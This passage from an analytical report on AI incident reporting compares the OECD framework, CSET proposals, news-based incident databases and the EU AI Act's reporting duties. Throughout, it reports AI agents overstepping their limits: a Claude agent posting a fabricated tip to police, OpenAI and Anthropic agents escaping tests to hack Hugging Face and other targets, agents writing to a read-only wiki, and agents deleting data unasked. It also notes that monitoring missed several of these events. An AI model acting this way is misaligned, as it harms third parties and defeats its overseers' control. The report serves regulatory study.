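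These explanations are weak precedents, because software generates them and the OECD warns readers not to take the monitor's content as its official view. Still, "hazard" seems the better classification for Philadelphia. The tip took up nobody's time while it sat in spam. The police did have to search their records and meet the company in October, but that was part of dealing with a disclosure. If it counted as harm, almost any hazard would become an incident as soon as someone looked into it. "Serious hazard" would require that the tip could plausibly have led to something like a wrongful arrest. That is doubtful because the tip described nobody, unless detectives had a description that was missing from the web page.

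Type of harm is mandatory even when no harm has occurred. The researcher has to tick the type of harm that might have followed, which here could be wasted police work, suspicion of an innocent person, or distress to the victim's family. The menu doesn't separate potential harm from actual harm, so someone who later counts the reports marked "reputational" will include cases in which nobody's reputation suffered, unless they also filter by severity.

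The link to the system is the hardest of the three. Claude wrote the false statement, which favours direct cause. But people at Anthropic had sent it to live websites with instructions that left room for what it did, and the annex lists inadequate monitoring and inappropriate application under operator error. The OECD's material is inconsistent on a similar question. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), its monitor entry on the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, attributes them to misconfigured test environments and describes the result as a malfunction that directly caused the unauthorised access. The annex, however, puts incorrect configuration under human error, which is an indirect link.

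Ticking both boxes is allowed and probably right. But many AI incidents involve both a bad output and a person who could have prevented it. If careful submitters tick both every time, the answers won't help anyone decide whether to work on the models or on the people running them.

### What an investigator would still need to know

The form has a field for the date of the first known occurrence but none for the date of discovery, so in this case it leaves out the delay, which was the police's main objection. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the department nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Hoefer points to at least three different clocks in the episode, and a submitter can enter the later dates only as free text.

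Delay can also lead to lost evidence. The Mitiga co-founder who wrote in TechRadar notes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. Philadelphia heard from Anthropic on day 81. The police still had the tip, but a department that followed the typical schedule would have had just over a week to save anything else. A field for whether someone has preserved the logs would be easy to add and would remind the submitter to do it.

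An investigator would also want the agent's full instructions. Besides the bans on creating accounts and on destructive submissions, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or make purchases. These rules cover actions that could cost money or damage a website, but they do not cover lying to strangers. The OECD form has no dedicated field for the agent's instructions, so they will appear only if the submitter knows them and thinks to include them in the description.

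The framework also has no field for the safeguards that were in place beforehand. Its question about action taken covers what people did about the risk and is aimed at those who work for the developer or deployer. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic had cut off live internet access for only some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations before it extended the cutoff to all internal ones. Anthropic also tested its new blocking measures on the reported cases, and they stopped every one. That is encouraging, though the company knew what the cases looked like. It remains unclear why monitoring missed the tip for ten weeks.

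It is also unclear whether the model was trying to deceive anyone, and Anthropic and the police describe the event quite differently. Based on the transcript, Anthropic says Claude seemed to be producing example content, though its view may change with more analysis. The police stressed that an AI system had presented fabricated information as though it came from a person who knew something about a homicide. Both descriptions can be true. Only the transcript could help decide how much weight to give Anthropic's description, and the police would not have had it when they found the tip.

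Perset and colleagues did not try to answer all of this. They write that particular regions or contexts may need additional guidelines, for example to get information about causes and mitigations from people with privileged access. The form would then be a first notice that a regulator can follow up. This is reasonable, but it makes the missing date of discovery more puzzling, because a regulator would want to check early on whether a report was late.

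### CSET's components and a database record

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for CSET, proposes that a mandatory report contain nine components: type of event, type of harm, mechanism of harm, severity factors, technical information, context, the people and organisations involved, the response, and ethical impact. The list is based on a comparison of AI incident databases with reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. It uses the OECD's categories for type of harm but is more detailed than the OECD framework elsewhere.

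| An investigator's question | OECD form | CSET components |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Date of first known occurrence (optional) | Start and end dates |
| When did someone discover it? | No field | Not listed |
| What instructions did the agent have? | Free text only | Goals and purpose; instructions not listed |
| Which safeguards already existed? | No field | Existing safeguards and policies |
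| How bad was it? | A grade, and an optional figure for harm | Seven factors, including duration, frequency and whether anyone can remedy the harm |
| What kind of system was it? | Name, task and autonomy (optional) | System card, model card and datasheet |

Dixon and Frase, unlike the OECD, distinguish near misses from hazards. A self-driving car running a stop sign at an empty junction is a near miss, while a hazard is only an unsafe condition. They want reporting to be mandatory for near misses and voluntary for hazards. The Philadelphia tip is clearly a near miss in their terms, because it reached the police website before something stopped it. On the OECD form, it gets the same grade as a loosely worded test that has never sent anything to anyone.

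One of their reasons for collecting near misses is that the reports can show what prevented the harm. In the Philadelphia case, the most useful fact for other police departments would be why the tip went to spam, but the OECD form doesn't prompt anyone to find out. If a filter detected something typical of machine-written text, other departments could copy it. If it flagged the tip only because the contact fields were blank, the next agent to fill them in might get through.

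Much of CSET's list depends on documents that only a developer can supply, and its seven severity factors are a lot to assess while an event is still unfolding. Dixon and Frase accept that some answers will come later, and they propose an independent agency to investigate. For citizens they suggest a shorter form that covers what happened, the circumstances and which AI system was involved, a detail the OECD leaves optional for everyone.

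A published record in the AI Incident Database arranges similar material differently. Incident 1499, dated 6 May 2026, lists Anthropic as the alleged developer, a law firm as an alleged deployer, and "judicial integrity" among the things harmed. It has separate entries for the implicated systems, the editor, and a software-assigned risk category, which here is false or misleading information.

Two features of that record would improve the OECD form. The record lists the developer and deployer separately, whereas the OECD form has a single field for organisations that "developed and/or deployed" the system. This makes no difference in the Philadelphia case, where Anthropic was both, but it would matter if a hospital had bought a faulty diagnostic tool. The record also has an incident number and a count of reports, two in this case, so that several reports can be linked to one incident. None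 of the 29 OECD criteria links reports this way, so a national authority that received one form from Anthropic and another from the police would have to add its own numbering to keep them together.

Where the three schemes agree, as they largely do on types of harm, it is partly because the people behind them have talked to each other. The OECD thanked both Frase and Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, for contributing to its framework.

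### Who uses the framework

Reporting under the framework is voluntary. Perset and colleagues say it mainly defines a data format and should complement national reporting rules, not replace them. They encourage national authorities to test it, and they planned to test it themselves by opening the OECD's monitor to outside submissions.

There is little public sign that anyone has adopted the framework. OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a post that introduced it to a general audience, said open submissions were still to come. OECD's *AI Incidents*, an undated overview page, says the OECD is developing a common framework with policymakers and experts, so it may predate the 2025 paper. Neither these pages nor the framework names a government or company that has adopted or tested the form. An authority could be using all or part of it without saying so, but the OECD would have good reason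 to publicise a national adopter if it had one.

Adoption might also bring less uniformity than the word "common" suggests. Countries can add mandatory criteria, so researchers could count on finding only the seven original ones everywhere. The title, the description and the supporting material can't be used for statistics until someone reads and codes them, and the submitter's details mostly show who is reporting. The other three are the link to the system, the severity and the type of harm, and two careful people could disagree on all of them about a single message to the Philadelphia police.

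## Public databases built from news reports

Few laws require anyone to report AI incidents, and no country is known to have adopted the OECD's form, so most public information about AI incidents comes from journalists. Two large databases collect their stories. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor does this almost entirely with software, while the AI Incident Database relies on outside contributors and human editors. A third project, the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sorts the AI Incident Database's records into categories. The totals are rising quickly, but that alone doesn't establish that AI is becoming more dangerous.

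### How the OECD's monitor works

The monitor gets its material from Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what happens next, in a daily process that the OECD has used since November 2024:

1. The software retrieves events tagged with AI concepts, such as generative AI or facial recognition. There are about 1,000 a day.
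2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using the OECD's definitions. Both work from a summary of the event.
3. The same models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. An "incident" becomes a "hazard" if two of its three articles describe a hazard, and it drops out if no article describes either.
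4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as country, type of harm and severity. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with it. If none does, the event becomes a new entry.

The majority rule in the third step guards against a single sensational article, but it can also cause the best-informed article to be outvoted. If one reporter documents an injury and two others write general pieces about the risk, the injury is recorded as a hazard.

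Irrelevant events are a bigger problem, because they make up at least 97 per cent of what the models process. If the models wrongly accepted one in a hundred of them, they would add about ten false entries a day. The OECD's methodology page doesn't give an error rate, but the monitor's front page gives some idea of what gets through. Of the first 17 entries on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* for 1 December 2026, six were hazards. Four of those six were forecasts or warnings, from a former OpenAI researcher, Denmark's central bank, a British bank regulator and the rating agency Fitch. A fifth was a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit, which the software classified as a hazard because it might create space debris. The OECD presumably didn't intend its definition of a hazard to cover every warning about a danger.

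### Late articles and double counting

The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days. The OECD warns that the software is likely to treat anything published later as a separate event. But coverage of a serious incident can continue for years, through lawsuits, inquiries and anniversaries. On 10 November 2026, for example, the monitor listed Australia's plan for an AI regulator as an incident because the plan followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website in June. The June breach therefore added to November's total, and it was counted twice if the monitor had also listed it when the news first broke.

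The software can also make mistakes within a single day. One entry for 1 December combines a test in Britain, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network, with real attacks on the Canadian government, so the monitor treated a simulation as actual harm. Another entry for that day appears to cover the same Canadian breach, which would mean the monitor counted it twice.

The OECD's methodology page gives two figures for the monitor's output, "around 10" incidents or hazards a day and an average of 30. The lower one is probably out of date. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the average in 2025 at about 330 a month, or 11 a day. Between 10 November and 2 December 2026, the monitor's total rose from about 18,935 to about 19,565, or 29 a day. Some of that increase could be older material, since the OECD is also reprocessing entries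 from before November 2024.

According to the methodology page, the OECD is still developing open submissions, and it also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

### The AI Incident Database and the MIT tracker

The AI Incident Database collects fewer incidents and checks them more carefully. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and a human editor decides whether it describes a distinct event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. All reports on the same event are grouped under one incident number. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. A fairly small group therefore determines much of what the database contains.

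| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | News events from Event Registry | Submitted reports, mostly news articles | The AI Incident Database |
| Who classifies | Language models | Human editors | Language models |
| Size | About 19,565 incidents and hazards (2 December 2026) | Incident numbers up to 1618 (end of July 2026) | No incidents of its own |
| Additions in 2026 | About 29 a day in November | 109 from February to April, 148 from May to July | Follows the AI Incident Database |

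The AI Incident Database grew by 365 incidents in nine months, including 108 added between November 2025 and January 2026. The OECD's monitor now adds 365 incidents in less than two weeks.

The database's additions also depend on what its editors choose to look for. Atherton (2026), one of the editors, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and work backwards. Fifteen of the 148 incidents added from May to July concern Kosovo, a country with fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Many additions also concern old incidents, such as a 2021 wrongful arrest in Maryland that was added in the same batch.

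Yearly charts are unreliable because the counts depend on how much time editors have to add incidents. The most recent year looks too low until the editors catch up, and a year in which they were short of time may always look too low. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) found a dip in 2022 and attributes it to limited data collection rather than a real fall in incidents.

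An incident number doesn't indicate how much harm there was, either. Discord's wrongful bans of more than 8,000 users share one number, while two delivery robot crashes into Chicago bus shelters, two days apart, have separate numbers.

The MIT tracker addresses a different problem, the difficulty of analysing an unsorted list of incidents. It uses language models to rate each incident's severity, assign it a risk level under the EU's AI Act, and classify its cause and the kind of risk involved. To test this, two experts independently classified the same ten incidents. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the experts' agreement with each other on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models met or exceeded this low standard when compared with the experts' agreed answers.

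The models did worst on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict. After the team rewrote the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human standard on everything. But the team wrote the new instructions using the same ten incidents, so it plans a larger test with some incidents held back.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, shows one way to make automated classification easier to check. Its coding instructions require a word-for-word quotation from the source material for every label, and a label is void if the quotation can't be found there. By contrast, a reader has to open the articles to check one of the OECD monitor's machine-written explanations. The instructions also exclude harm that a source reports only as a fear, which would remove many of the OECD monitor's hazards.

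### Why a count is not a rate

The OECD's monitor added entries more than twice as fast in November 2026 as it did on average in 2025. AI might have become more dangerous in that time, but people also used it more, and journalists may have become keener to write about it. The number of reports depends on all three:

reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × chance that someone reports an incident

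If reports triple while use grows fivefold, and the chance of an incident being reported stays the same, then the number of incidents has also tripled. But incidents per use have fallen by 40 per cent, to 3/5 of their earlier rate.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about reporting. If journalists had become twice as likely to cover an incident, incidents per use would have fallen by 70 per cent. If they had become half as likely, incidents per use would have risen by 20 per cent. Both results, like the original estimate, are consistent with reports tripling. Nobody directly measures the chance that an incident is reported.

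*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing effects on how many incidents reach the AI Incident Database over time. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but as AI becomes routine, each failure is less likely to make the news. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably much the stronger effect. Evidence from aviation suggests that the press doesn't always lose interest, though. According to research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became rarer.

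The OECD tries to adjust for growing news coverage by dividing the number of incidents and hazards by the number of all AI events in the news. According to the monitor's front page, this share has fallen. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) called it stable. Either result is some evidence against the idea that AI news is increasingly about harm. But the share doesn't measure how often AI use leads to harm, because the denominator is the number of news events rather than the amount of use. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' stock prices, the share would fall even if no system had become safer.

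The same caution applies to the themes of news coverage. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and sorts them by whether their share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. The number of reports on a theme can grow even as its share declines. For example, a theme that falls from 20 to 10 per cent of a total that has tripled has 50 per cent more reports than before.

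### An attempt to estimate a rate

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from use for one problem, chatbots that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They compared conversations from 2024 and 2025 in which people in the United States sought support for thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
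| The same, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The 77 entries shrank to three because most were repeated coverage, often of lawsuits, or general articles about what chatbots might do. Human editing reduced this problem in the AI Incident Database but didn't remove it. Three of its 12 incidents for 2025 were reports of safety tests, and three more were composite stories. Two of the composites were so broad that the software's estimate of the harm in all 12 ranged from about 10,000 to 110,000 cases.

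Mengesha and colleagues based their estimates of conversations on other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers combined these figures with estimates of chatbot use, and assumed that other companies' products were similar. They concluded that total harm had grown while each conversation had become safer.

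This is better than counting headlines, but the conclusion depends heavily on one company's tests. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate that about 60 per cent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, falling to 8 per cent by the end of the year. The table shows a drop from 60 to 33 per cent because it averages the 2025 figures over the year. If companion apps, which are popular with teenagers, didn't improve in the same way, the estimate is too optimistic. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. When they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, they found a 59 per cent chance that harm per conversation was falling while use grew, a 10 per cent chance that both were rising, and a 32 per cent chance that the data were inconclusive.

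For other kinds of harm, there isn't even a rough estimate of how often AI is used. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in deepfake scams or cyberattacks, because attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts go unreported. Scams and impersonation were the largest category of incidents added to the AI Incident Database from May to July, accounting for 27 of the 148. The data are probably best for self-driving vehicles, because official crash filings provide a direct count of harm.

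### Which incidents reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that an incident has to pass through before it enters a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the incident and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If half the incidents that reached each stage got through it, fewer than two in a hundred would enter the database.

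Dramatic events with an obvious AI system and an identifiable victim, such as a fatal robotaxi crash, reach these databases most easily. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. As with a biased hiring program, each decision looks normal on its own, and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern.

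Public databases also have gaps in their coverage of harm to children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 child-related incidents from the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database and a third repository, AIAAIC. These sources probably under-count slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot. Every account came from an adult or an institution, such as a reporter, litigant or regulator, rather than from a child.

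Language affects the AI Incident Database more visibly than the OECD's monitor. In early 2026 Atherton searched Balkan news sources and fact-checking services for incidents the database had missed, some from 2023 and 2024. Automation helps the OECD's monitor find incidents that a volunteer reading the English-language press could easily miss. Its entries for 10 November included a shopping scam in Serbia, a WhatsApp fraud in Turkey and a dispute over disability reviews in Bulgaria. But the software can only retrieve published reports, so it misses harm where the press is weak or afraid to report.

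The databases also include little of what happens inside AI companies. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies only 2 per cent of reported incidents as occurring before deployment. METR found such cases in developers' internal records, so the low figure probably reflects what journalists can find out. The AI Incident Database includes the July break-in at Hugging Face (Incident 1604), but only because the companies involved disclosed it.

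The databases' results also depend on how they define an incident. The MIT tracker shows no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year from 2015 to 2025. The OECD's monitor listed job cuts at Qantas and planned layoffs at the software company SAP as incidents within about two weeks in November 2026. Much of this difference comes from the rules for inclusion, so it is weak evidence that AI had suddenly begun to affect employment.

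### What the databases can still show

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of failure happens, even if the sampling is biased. Once duplicates and general stories are removed, the number of cases also gives a minimum for the true total. Mengesha and colleagues use this minimum to keep an estimate from falling below the harm already on record, although it is usually too low to affect the result much.

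The databases are also useful for studying how harm happens, which doesn't require a representative sample. Atherton's Balkan searches turned up fake videos of well-known doctors and other public figures selling remedies in Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Taken together, these seemingly local cases show fraudsters reusing one method and changing the face to suit the country, so platforms can look for that method in places where nobody has reported it yet. In the same period, Atherton noticed a group of incidents in which AI agents deleted things without being asked to, including a company's production database and 15 years of family photographs. Developers can test for these specific failures before release, although the cases don't show how often agents cause them.

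## Reporting duties in European Union law

Databases built from news reports miss incidents that companies keep private. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities under two separate duties. One covers *high-risk AI systems*, meaning systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. The other covers the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Only the second duty has much practical effect yet, because legislators have postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

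Both duties use the definition of a serious incident in the European Commission's *Article 3*, point 49, which is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets these results, though it formally concerns only high-risk systems.

| Result in Article 3(49) | The Commission's reading in the draft |
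|---|---|
| (a) "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | Includes a hospital stay, or a psychological illness that impairs daily life |
| (b) "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure" | Irreversible if, for example, a power substation would take years to replace or patient records are lost for good |
| (c) "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | Only significant interference with rights on a large scale |
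| (d) "serious harm to property or the environment" | Damaged property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage exceeds 5 per cent of the purchase price |

The EU definition of a serious incident is narrower than the OECD's, which also covers harm from the development of AI systems and serious breaches of labour and intellectual property law. The EU definition also excludes near misses, however bad the outcome could have been.

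### High-risk systems: Article 73

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. A deployer that notices a serious incident, such as a bank using credit-scoring software, must tell the provider first and then the authority.

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report an incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was responsible. The limit is two days for disruption of critical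 infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states at once.

A company gets longer to report a death than a power failure, probably because disrupted infrastructure can go on hurting people while the company investigates. This fits the Commission's description of early warning as the first purpose of the duty.

A provider that doesn't have all the facts in time may send an incomplete report and complete it later. Under the Commission's draft, a company that can't tell within two days whether a disruption is "irreversible" should send a first report anyway. This is the phased approach that Wei and Heim discuss, although Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report.

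The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples of such alterations include software updates, changes to log files and overwriting training data. Fixing a dangerous fault quickly will often require a software update, but the provider doesn't need permission for it, so a message to the authority beforehand would be enough. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

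Some providers have less to report because other laws already cover them. Article 73 requires makers of AI medical devices to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission's examples of indirect harm are therefore a little unhelpful. Two of the four involve software that misleads a doctor, and the makers of such software would often report the patient's injury under medical device law instead.

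### When the duty for high-risk systems takes effect

The AI Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template that September, almost two months late. Consultation on the draft closed in November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. There was still no sign of a final version in early December 2026.

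Companies don't urgently need it, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) changed the Act's timetable. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The most natural reading is that no system is legally high-risk before those dates, so providers have nothing to report under Article 73 until then.

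Older systems may remain exempt for longer, because the Act will cover a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. For example, a company might launch a recruitment program in 2026, make only small changes to it, and find in 2029 that it has been rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity. Article 73 wouldn't require a report, although discrimination law would still apply. This exemption is not open-ended for systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2030.

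The same regulation changed who receives some of the reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. For example, OpenAI would report to the AI Office about a recruitment tool it built on a GPT model, while a small firm with a tool built on the same model would still report to the national authority. The AI Office has to pass the information on to a national authority, but two similar failures could still be reported to different authorities at first.

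### General-purpose models: Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models with capabilities advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. This duty has applied since August 2025, a year before the AI Office gained the power to enforce it.

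The Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, does so in Commitment 9 and its four measures. The code's time limits start when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the code.

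| Event | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |
| Follow-up | A complete report, with no fixed deadline | An update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

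The reports should eventually cover the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the company's response and the root cause. They should also mention near misses that seem connected with the incident. A company therefore has no duty to report a near miss on its own, but the AI Office may learn of it from the report on a related incident.

A company that misses one of the code's deadlines hasn't automatically broken the law. In the 2026 regulation, legislators described the codes as having "limited legal effect", and signing one doesn't create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. Still, a signatory that took three weeks to report a cyberattack would have trouble explaining why that wasn't undue delay, because it had agreed that five days was feasible.

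According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a template for these reports dates from November 2025, so companies had it well before the incidents of summer 2026.

### Does the law cover the Hugging Face break-in?

The July break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit Article 3(49) well. Nobody was injured. Hugging Face is very important to AI developers but hard to call critical infrastructure, and the damage wasn't irreversible. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right, so a large theft of users' data might have met the third condition. But according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the attack didn't affect other customer-facing models, datasets or software packages.

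The remaining possibility is serious harm to property. The Commission's draft treats damage as serious when property can no longer be used as intended. The private code the agents took still works, although its theft is a real loss to the owner. The draft doesn't govern Article 55, so the AI Office could take a broader view, but it would have to explain why the same words mean something different for a general-purpose model.

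The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models address this problem by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code of Practice does the same, and gives cyberattacks and a model's copying of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as examples. The break-in clearly qualifies on that reading. The reading is sensible, because a cyberattack is among the worst things such a model could do and the damage may not be visible for months. But guidelines can't amend a law, so a company challenging a fine in court could argue that Article 3(49) is a complete list and that cybersecurity isn't on it.

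The Act is even harder to apply because OpenAI used an internal model. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. That exclusion seems to cover the research model behind most of the July attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers who spoke to the press therefore doubted that the Act covered the case.

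A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took the opposing view. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This makes sense as policy, since an attack harms its victim whether or not the model was on sale, but it is harder to find in the text. The exemption for testing doesn't extend to testing "in real-world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, which doesn't describe an accidental escape.

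The Commission has two better arguments. The first is that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from *developing* their models, as well as from selling and using them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The second is that OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, when the break-in began. The Commission's case therefore looks fairly strong for Sol but weak for the research model, which is a problem because the research model played the main part in the break-in.

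### What the companies reported

On 31 July 2026, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's incidents were the three break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. The officials said they were informed "bilaterally", which could mean a formal report under Article 55 or something less formal.

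OpenAI seems to have met the code's five-day limit for reporting the Hugging Face break-in. Its investigators found the Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, and the company went public the next day, having already told the Commission. But responders had discovered the takeover of OpenAI's internal server on 5 July. If the five days ran from then, the report was due by 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. Whether a takeover inside OpenAI's own network was a *serious* breach in the code's sense is debatable, but if OpenAI had treated it as one, the AI Office would have received a report before anyone outside the company was harmed.

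Another case became public in September. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had saved results and left hints for later agents on DseWiki, a German site where software developers share and edit pages. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The agents were allowed to read the site but not to write on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. Some also tried to exploit the site's security flaws.

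The researchers published their findings on 4 September. Three days later the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but he declined to give the date. The date matters because a report filed in July would mean that the reporting system had worked before the case became public, while one filed on 5 September would mean that the AI Office had learned of the case from four volunteers. The Next Web reported that outside researchers found the activity and that none of the existing monitoring had caught it, which suggests the second possibility.

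The wiki case also does not clearly fall under any part of Article 3(49). Thousands of unwanted edits are a nuisance to a site's operators, but probably not serious harm to property. OpenAI reported the case anyway, so companies may be reporting more than the text requires, perhaps because filing a report is easier than arguing later about whether they should have filed one.

### The AI Office's inquiry

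The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the office's first formal requests to 29 August. These included a set on security, external testing and monitoring that went to developers of some of the most advanced models.

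On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office considered insufficient.

The Commission asked the companies a second round of questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had sent incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It therefore wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. She added that the companies were sometimes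 unaware of what their agents were doing.

Those are basic questions for a regulator to ask 15 months after the duty took effect. They suggest that individual reports, even if accurate, don't provide a count of incidents. Virkkunen's last point is more troubling, because every deadline in the Act and the code starts when somebody becomes aware of something. A company with poor monitoring therefore has fewer incidents to report and misses no deadline. The only remedy is to enforce the separate duty to monitor models, which may be why the August requests covered monitoring.

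The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission had not found that either company had broken the law.

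### One system, one event

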